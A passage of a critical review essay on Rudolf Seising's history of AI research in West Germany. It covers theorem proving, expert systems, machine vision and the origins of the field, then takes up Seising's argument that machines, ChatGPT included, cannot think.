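- not *p*, or *q*
- not *q*

The first two share *p* with opposite signs, so the program cancels it, leaving *q*. This cancels with "not *q*", and nothing is left. The denial has led to a contradiction, so the formula is valid. In predicate logic the program must also find values for the variables that make two statements match. Robinson proved that resolution finds every contradiction in a finite number of steps, but each match adds a new statement to the list, which soon grows very rapidly.

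In his doctoral dissertation of 1967, Veenker tried to keep the list short. His program kept a new statement only if it had a single part, like *q* above, and no "or". This made the search smaller, but the program could miss contradictions. Seising gives an example with four statements: "*A* or *B*", "*A* or not *B*", "not *A* or *B*" and "not *A* or not *B*". They can't all be true, but each has two parts, so Veenker's program had nothing to start from.

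The remedy was to add a hypothesis. If one assumes *A*, the last two statements give *B* and "not *B*", so *A* must be false. If one assumes "not *A*", the first two statements give the same contradiction. Veenker thought that choosing good hypotheses was perhaps the really creative part of a mathematician's work. He wanted people to do that part and the machine to do the laborious rest.

Veenker illustrated this in 1970 with a puzzle from the newspaper *Die Zeit*, about four women and four men in a commune who decide to marry. The program could deduce nothing from the conditions alone. He tried the hypothesis that Ulf marries Angelika, and it led to a contradiction. Then he tried Ulf and Birgit, and the program found the other three couples. The solution took about five seconds.

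A harder problem was to show that the square root of a prime number is irrational. A rival program by Jared Darlington produced 250 new statements in 7 minutes, while Veenker's program needed only 139 but took 30 minutes.

Seising concludes that automated theorem proving cannot succeed in general without interaction between human and machine. This is true of Veenker's program, which needed hypotheses from outside, but it is too strong as a claim about the whole field. Resolution needs no hints, although it may need more time and memory than anyone has, and programs can propose their own hypotheses, as AI systems for mathematics now do. The theorem of Church and Turing doesn't support his conclusion either, because nobody has shown that mathematicians can decide every formula.

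### Bibel and Siekmann

Veenker worked in isolation, and his early programs had almost no influence. Bibel wrote in 2007 that they had gone practically unnoticed. Bibel and Siekmann were far better known, and researchers around the world followed their groups' work. The 2023 chapter deals with them only in passing, and the final report is brief.

Bibel, at the Technical University of Munich, wanted to establish logic programming as an alternative to the usual ways of writing software. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers, so running a program amounts to proving something. Siekmann had gone to the University of Essex for a doctorate in AI, which he could not yet study at home. He later worked in Karlsruhe and Kaiserslautern, where he researched interactive provers. His approach thus had something in common with Veenker's division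 of labour between mathematician and machine.

Seising and Piel add that the German work led to many systems, with uses in logic programming and in writing and checking software. Some of these systems are now in the online Theorem Prover Museum.

### Language, images, expert systems and cognitive science

Müller found that research on language began in the early 1960s among linguists, who wanted to use the computer as a tool for their own subject. In the mid-1970s the aim shifted to communication between people and machines, partly because the government now preferred to fund applications. A project at the Institute for the German Language in Mannheim to build a question-answering system also shifted to this aim, but then failed to meet the demands of practical use.

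Pfau's main figure is the physicist Hans-Hellmut Nagel, who worked on automatically evaluating photographs of particle tracks at DESY, the accelerator centre in Hamburg. When he became a professor of computer science there in 1971, he turned to film sequences and the idea of having a computer describe them in words. Pfau also found that computers were expensive and often went wrong, so they seldom brought the savings physicists had hoped for, but the researchers persisted.

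Expert systems were the first attempt to sell AI. Tschandl describes a boom that began after reports of a commercial success in the United States in 1980 and a large Japanese programme in 1982. It ended, in Tschandl's account, in the early 1990s, when the Japanese programme missed its goals and few systems had made money. In one passage, Seising and Piel instead blame the end of the boom on one West German research centre's trouble transferring its system BABYLON to companies, but that alone could hardly have ended a boom that also involved Siemens and Nixdorf.

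Cognitive science became visible in West Germany only in the 1980s. Piel studied a Munich discussion group that met monthly for about ten years. The group had little lasting effect because the boundaries between disciplines were too firm. From 1985 on, national funding programmes did more to connect researchers.

### Testing the thesis of many origins

Seising and Piel's central thesis is that AI in West Germany formed out of several disciplines, including mathematics, physics, linguistics and psychology, before it became a branch of computer science. Seising writes in the introduction to the 2023 volume that one cannot identify a clear starting point for it.

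Three of the cases support this well. In the 1960s, Veenker wanted to prove theorems, the linguists in Mannheim to study German, and Nagel to measure particle tracks. They had different employers, and Seising thinks that people interested in AI in separate fields hardly knew of one another.

The government's funding rules help to explain why they remained apart. In 1970 a federal programme began to build up computer science at the universities. It listed thirteen research areas, and AI was not among them. Seising attributes this partly to the name, which made people suspect that AI was not serious science. But the programme did fund some AI research under other names, such as pattern recognition and image processing. Nagel's chair was officially for the "digital processing of continuous signals", one of the thirteen areas, though he remarked in 1971 that his plans belonged to what people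 called "Artificial Intelligence" in English.

Seising contrasts this with the United States, where psychologists and philosophers took part in AI or criticised it almost from the start. In West Germany, by his account, mathematicians and electrical engineers fought over control of computer science. The contrast is probably real but easy to exaggerate. Seising himself points out that the American computing society ACM did not include AI in its 1965 course recommendations either.

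Expert systems and cognitive science are weaker evidence for the thesis. Both grew rapidly in West Germany in the 1980s, when the country already had an organised AI community, so we can learn from them how AI developed there but little about how it began.

The design is also a problem because the team chose five fields in advance. These led into different disciplines, so the team was likely to find several origins. A harder test would be to start with the people who came together as AI researchers and ask where each had come from.

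On 18 February 1975 Veenker, by then a professor in Bonn, held an informal meeting on "Künstliche Intelligenz" that about thirty people attended. They decided to seek a place in the German computer society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, and to meet again in October. They also started a newsletter, which Nagel sent out from May. Herbert Stoyan, another AI pioneer, believed that Veenker got the idea from a talk on AI by the American Nils Nilsson at a congress in Stockholm in 1974. If this is right, the research had many German origins, but the researchers came together at a fairly definite time and under an American name.

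Some of the people the team wanted to interview died before it could reach them. The team also could not question Veenker, who called the first meeting and died in 1996, or Bauer, who had argued hardest against the field and died in 2015. The 46 interviews were with AI researchers, so their accounts of the years of rejection come mainly from people whose work had been rejected. Ministry and university files can partly correct this, but they are more likely to record a decision than the conversations that led to it.

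### Delays, gaps and publications

Seising and Piel report that the pandemic closed archives for months, in some cases for more than a year, and made it too risky to visit interviewees, some of whom were over eighty. The work fell about a year behind, and the ministry extended the project by twelve months. The project also went over budget because the museum had at first put two employees in the wrong pay grade and the whole team received pay rises and special payments.

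The two authors also list fields that still need a history, including neural networks, statistical methods and robotics. Neural networks and statistical methods are the most serious gaps, because today's AI is based on machine learning. Pfau studied the group of the Karlsruhe engineer Karl Steinbuch, whose "learning matrix" of 1961 is sometimes called Germany's first artificial neural network, but her case study ends around 1970. Nobody on the team followed neural networks into the 1990s, when German researchers developed important ideas about them. IGGI's work therefore covers only part of how West German research led to the AI of the 2020s.

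The main publication so far is the 2023 volume, which contains one case study by each of the five researchers and is free to download. In the same year the team edited a special issue of *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* on European perspectives on AI. It includes an article about computer chess and AI in East Germany, which the project did not cover.

The sources the project gathered may prove as useful as its studies. Former professors gave the team large collections of private papers, which are going to the museum's archive together with the interview recordings. Other historians have already asked to use the recordings.

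The team also planned five monographs, one for each field, and a volume of selected interviews. In June 2024, when the books were still unfinished, Seising and Piel expected Piel's to appear that year, Seising's, Pfau's and the interviews in 2025, and Tschandl's and Müller's in 2026. The Deutsches Museum's project page gives Pfau the title of doctor, so she has evidently completed the dissertation on which her book is based. But the page names none of the six books, and the forecasts alone don't show that any of them, including Seising's, had appeared by late 2026.

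## Whether machines think, and the research since 2024

The IGGI team wrote mainly for historians. Seising has also written for general readers on the philosophical question of whether machines think. He states his view that they do not in the title of a 2021 book, *Es denkt nicht! Die vergessenen Geschichten der KI* ("It does not think! The forgotten histories of AI"). One can hold this view however well machines play chess, diagnose illnesses or write letters, since they might do all this without thinking.

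Edy Portmann, a Swiss computer scientist, published a two-page review of the book in the journal *Informatik Spektrum* in 2021. He had edited a volume with Seising two years earlier, so he was another friendly colleague.

Seising argues for his answer in a 2024 essay, *Von der Mannigfaltigkeit der KI-Geschichte* ("On the diversity of AI history"). He first gave it as a talk at a philosophy conference of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, which printed it in the dossier *Wie viel KI brauchen wir?* ("How much AI do we need?"). He complains that people argue heatedly about ChatGPT but seldom ask where AI came from. He adds that "intelligence" and "thinking" have no agreed definition, which lets headline writers use whichever meaning sounds most exciting.

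### Imitation and prediction

According to the essay's subtitle, statistical prediction and the imitation of human intelligence both shaped the term "artificial intelligence". The essay also discusses attempts to copy the brain, but as part of the history of neural networks.

Seising starts his discussion of whether machines think with imitation. A computer is a logical machine, because its circuits either carry a current or do not, and engineers can build the logical operations "and", "or" and "if" from them. After the Second World War, people regarded long chains of logical inference as the rule-governed core of thought. Once machines could carry out these inferences, it was natural to ask whether they could also perceive, remember and learn.

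In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a questioner has to tell from written answers whether the other player is a human or a machine. In Seising's account, Turing concluded that we must credit a machine that passes for human with thinking equal to ours. Turing was more cautious in his article, where he called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and offered the game in its place.

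Turing also predicted that by about 2000 people would speak of thinking machines as a matter of course, because the word "thinking" would have changed its meaning. Seising replies that even in 2024 not everybody spoke this way, though he sees such "unreflected" remarks spreading. This shows that Turing got the date wrong, but how people talk isn't evidence of whether machines think.

The American programs of the 1950s also imitated human thinking. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist simulated the way people prove theorems, and their General Problem Solver was supposed to simulate human thought in general. Seising says the General Problem Solver failed because the task was too complex. Expert systems such as MYCIN, which used 450 rules to suggest treatments for infections, had limited success but fell short of what their promoters promised. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland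 named this tradition "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence".

Seising's other source, prediction, begins with a draughts program that the engineer Arthur Samuel described in 1959. It improved with practice by giving higher values to moves that had led to success, while the program itself stayed the same. Seising treats these values as probabilities of winning, and defines learning algorithms as ones that return a better result with a certain probability. This definition is too narrow, because a program can learn without any element of chance. Samuel's program rated a position by adding up weighted features of the board, and these ratings were scores rather than probabilities.

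The essay is more original on statistics, which histories of AI often leave out. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels over Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The researchers had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables. They built a model from the first five years and tested it on the last two, but the usual statistical methods did not produce an acceptable forecast.

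One of them was the statistician Leo Breiman, who drew on this experience in a 2001 article about two "cultures" of modelling. In statistical modelling, the researcher first assumes how the data arise. For example, a researcher might assume that ozone rises in proportion to temperature and falls in proportion to wind speed, with some random variation, and then estimate the proportions. In algorithmic modelling, the researcher makes no such assumption, but uses an algorithm to find any rule that predicts well and judges the rule by its success on new data. The rule may be too complicated for anyone to draw an explanation from it. Breiman wanted statisticians to adopt this approach, which had developed largely outside universities.

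Seising uses board games to compare the old AI with the new. In November 1951 Dietrich Prinz, who had fled from Germany to Britain, ran what was probably the first chess program on a computer. It tried every move and reply, and took 15 minutes to find a checkmate in two moves. IBM's Deep Blue also relied mainly on searching huge numbers of moves when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go has far too many possible moves for this approach. DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the game in 2015 and 2016 with a neural network trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

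The contrast is useful but inexact, because AlphaGo also searched ahead, using its network to decide which moves were worth examining. Seising himself says that the old and new approaches overlapped and that researchers still pursue both.

Seising classes ChatGPT as algorithmic modelling. Such a language model calculates a probability for every next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To take invented figures, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole ending is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

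But ChatGPT also belongs to the other history. It learned to predict text written mostly by people, so predicting well meant imitating them. OpenAI then had people rate its answers and adjusted it towards the ones they preferred, a step the essay leaves out. ChatGPT's neural network is also distantly descended from attempts to model the brain.

### No big bang

In his 2023 article "Kein KI-Urknall. Nirgends" ("No AI big bang. Anywhere"), Seising argues against the idea that AI has a single founding moment. The usual candidate is a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College in the United States. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester had applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money to discuss whether one could build intelligent machines.

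The 2024 essay contains plenty of evidence for Seising's view. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of nerve cells in 1943. The German engineer Konrad Zuse was thinking about chess in the 1940s while he designed a programming language. Turing and David Champernowne began a chess algorithm around 1946, before they had a machine that could run it. In 1952 Turing played a game by working through the instructions on paper, taking about half an hour per move.

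These examples show that the techniques are older than Dartmouth. They are weaker evidence against the view that the organised field began there, because the Dartmouth organisers gave the research its name and McCarthy and Minsky soon founded a laboratory. West Germany had a similar sequence, with scattered work in several disciplines before the 1975 meeting in Bonn.

### Brains as computers, computers as brains

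In 2022 Seising, Helen Piel and Christian Götter wrote about the computer metaphor, the idea that the mind works like a computer, by processing information, and about the fear that machines will make people obsolete. The two subjects are closely linked, because if a mind is a kind of computer, then a faster computer with more memory may look like a better mind.

The comparison was first made in the opposite direction. McCulloch and Pitts treated a nerve cell as a logical switch that fires when enough of its inputs are active. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if both must be active, or "or" if one is enough. Seising describes how the mathematician John von Neumann borrowed this vocabulary in 1945 for the planned computer EDVAC, writing "neuron" for a switch and "memory" for a store. According to Seising, nobody had shown that brains and computers were alike in principle, and von Neumann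 had clearly simplified a great deal. Few people now notice that "memory", which engineers still use for computers, was a metaphor.

This history is a good reason not to treat the shared words as evidence for the comparison, but it doesn't prove the comparison false, since a metaphor may turn out to be right. Seising returned to the subject in November 2025 at a Munich conference on the humanising of AI. The title of his talk, "La machine homme", reverses the title of *L'homme machine* ("Man a Machine"), an eighteenth-century book by the French philosopher La Mettrie.

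### The argument over thinking

In the last part of the 2024 essay, headed "Auch NFAI denkt nicht" ("New-fangled AI doesn't think either"), Seising argues that ChatGPT did not think up its answers, because it strung words together according to calculated probabilities. In his view, the answers have meaning only when we recognise it in them, that is, when we think it, "denn Künstliche Intelligenz kann nicht denken!" ("for artificial intelligence cannot think!").

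That final clause assumes what Seising needs to prove, but the sentence before it contains a better argument. The shadow on a sundial falls on the figure three whether or not anyone is there, but it means three o'clock only to someone who can read it. Perhaps ChatGPT's sentences, too, have meaning only for the people who read them. The philosopher John Searle made an argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man could answer perfectly without understanding either the questions or his answers.

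The best case against Seising comes from functionalism, the view that what makes something a thought is the function it performs. A belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state is normally caused by rain and leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. On this view, the state can be in nerve cells or silicon, so a machine that performs the same function thinks. A functionalist can answer Searle that the man is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole.

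Whether machines can think depends largely on whether simulating thinking is the same as thinking. A computer that simulates addition does add, but one that simulates a storm produces no rain. Functionalists believe that thinking is like addition. Searle thought that understanding was more like the storm, because it depends on what brains physically do.

A functionalist can also object to Seising's reasoning from a technique's origin. A model could predict what follows "37 × 48 =" by having memorised 1776. But there are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that gave the right product for all of them would have to calculate. Training it to predict would then have produced an ability to multiply. Similarly, natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and it produced humans who can prove theorems.

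A functionalist would have to know what happens inside ChatGPT, and which of the functions found there amount to thinking, to decide whether it thinks. Sounding like a thinker isn't enough, because a giant table of ready-made answers might also win Turing's game, and hardly anyone would say that the table thinks. Seising says a good deal about how ChatGPT's developers trained it and what it produces, but very little about what happens inside it. His essay gives sound reasons not to infer thought from fluent text. It doesn't establish that machines cannot think, and its flat last sentence is hard to reconcile with his own remark that the word has no agreed definition.

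The AI proofs of 2026 bear on part of this dispute. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a major open problem about the limits of computation. The release included a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such results count against the idea that AI can only rearrange what people have already written, though Seising's essay does not explicitly claim this limit. They do not settle what "thinking" means, because someone who believes it requires consciousness can accept the proof and still deny that the machine thought.

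### History against fear and hype

Seising also wanted the history of AI to inform public debate. In their final report on IGGI, he and Piel say that the project's findings should make it possible to answer exaggerated claims about AI, both fears and "euphoric fantasies of salvation", with well-founded positions. They also hope that people who hear AI spoken of as one thing will learn how many different methods the name covers.

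History is probably better at correcting false claims about the past than at predicting what comes next. The failure of expert systems shows that investors and governments have overestimated AI before, but skeptics have been wrong too. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw could say only that the chess programs of the day could beat a beginner. Anyone who dismissed the early hopes for computer chess would have been right for decades, until a program beat the world champion 39 years later.

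Seising has continued this public work since IGGI ended. In January 2025 he spoke at the museum on what is "intelligent" about so-called AI, in a series about AI as a promise of salvation. Museumsfernsehen's *Don't trust the Hype?!* announces a symposium on AI as a brand that he helped to organise. The panel included the computer historian Thomas Haigh and Tamiko Thiel, an artist who had worked on the design of AI supercomputers. The question for the panel was whether the present boom is another "AI summer", a period of high hopes that ends in disappointment, or something fundamentally new.

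Seising has no known public position on AI regulation, catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his 2024 essay, he mentions "opportunities and risks" and moral questions only as things society has to discuss. None of the talks listed in the Deutsches Museum's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, has any of these subjects in its title.

### Machine vision at work

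Seising's main new project applies his interest in the computer metaphor to human sight. He has led it since June 2024 with the sociologist Michael Heinlein of the Institute for Social Science Research (ISF) in Munich. The idea came out of the two institutes' cooperation during IGGI. Dinah Pfau, who had studied image processing for IGGI, does the historical research. The German Research Foundation (DFG) is funding the project until June 2027.

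The historians want to know how human vision became a question of information processing. A factory inspector looking for scratches was once simply a person with good eyes and experience. To automate the job, engineers have to treat looking as something they can measure, separate from the person and turn into data. The Deutsches Museum's *Artificial Vision at Work* sets out three lines of research:

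- the twentieth-century shift towards describing vision in terms of information and statistics;
- the influence of computers on how scientists studied perception and what they thought it was;
- the connections between that research and present uses in robotics, medicine and industry.

Much of the early work involved experiments on animals, so the project deals with physiology as well as engineering.

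Heinlein's team studies present-day workplaces. The DFG's *Artificial Vision at Work* describes two case studies, in medicine and in industrial inspection, which compare machines that assist human looking with machines that replace it. The sociologists examine changes in individual tasks, the organisation of work and whole occupations. The historians then trace the models of vision behind the machines. This design could show whether an assumption made in a laboratory decades ago still affects what an inspector or a doctor does. Proving that the assumption caused the present practice will be harder, because many other things also shape a workplace.

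The Deutsches Museum reports reading, talks and research in four archives for 2025, but no finished findings. In July the project held a workshop in Munich. Its programme, *Historical and Sociological Perspectives on the digital Transformation* (2025), lists ten speakers from Germany, France and the United States. Seising spoke there about perception and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine. That autumn he gave two talks, titled "Learning like an octopus", on another pattern-recognition machine of the 1950s.

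His 2025 publications come from other work. With his museum colleague Ulf Hashagen he edited *Algorithmische Wissenskulturen*, a 451-page volume on how computers changed the sciences, and wrote its chapter on the history of algorithms and data. The museum's list for 2025 does not include his IGGI book on theorem proving, which he had expected to publish that year.

### A performance about talking to machines

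The other new project, on how AI is changing communication between people and machines, ran only from December 2024 to November 2025. The Leibniz Association, the group of research institutes to which the museum belongs, funded it through a programme on social upheavals since the 1970s. The Leibniz-Lab's *Gesellschaftliche Umbrüche und Transformationen* (2025) lists communication and digitalisation among the programme's subjects, along with the changes in eastern Germany after 1989.

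Seising and Piel worked with the artist Janet Grau and with Pamela Pachl of the Leibniz Institute for the German Language. In several workshops they turned pictures, sound recordings and archive documents into an interactive performance, "Hallo Zukunft! Das Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz" ("Hello Future! The Age of Artificial Intelligence"). According to the Deutsches Museum, it premiered at the museum's Festival der Zukunft on 5 July 2025, and the group performed a slightly altered version at the Technoseum in Mannheim on 19 October. A recording of the Munich performance is on YouTube.
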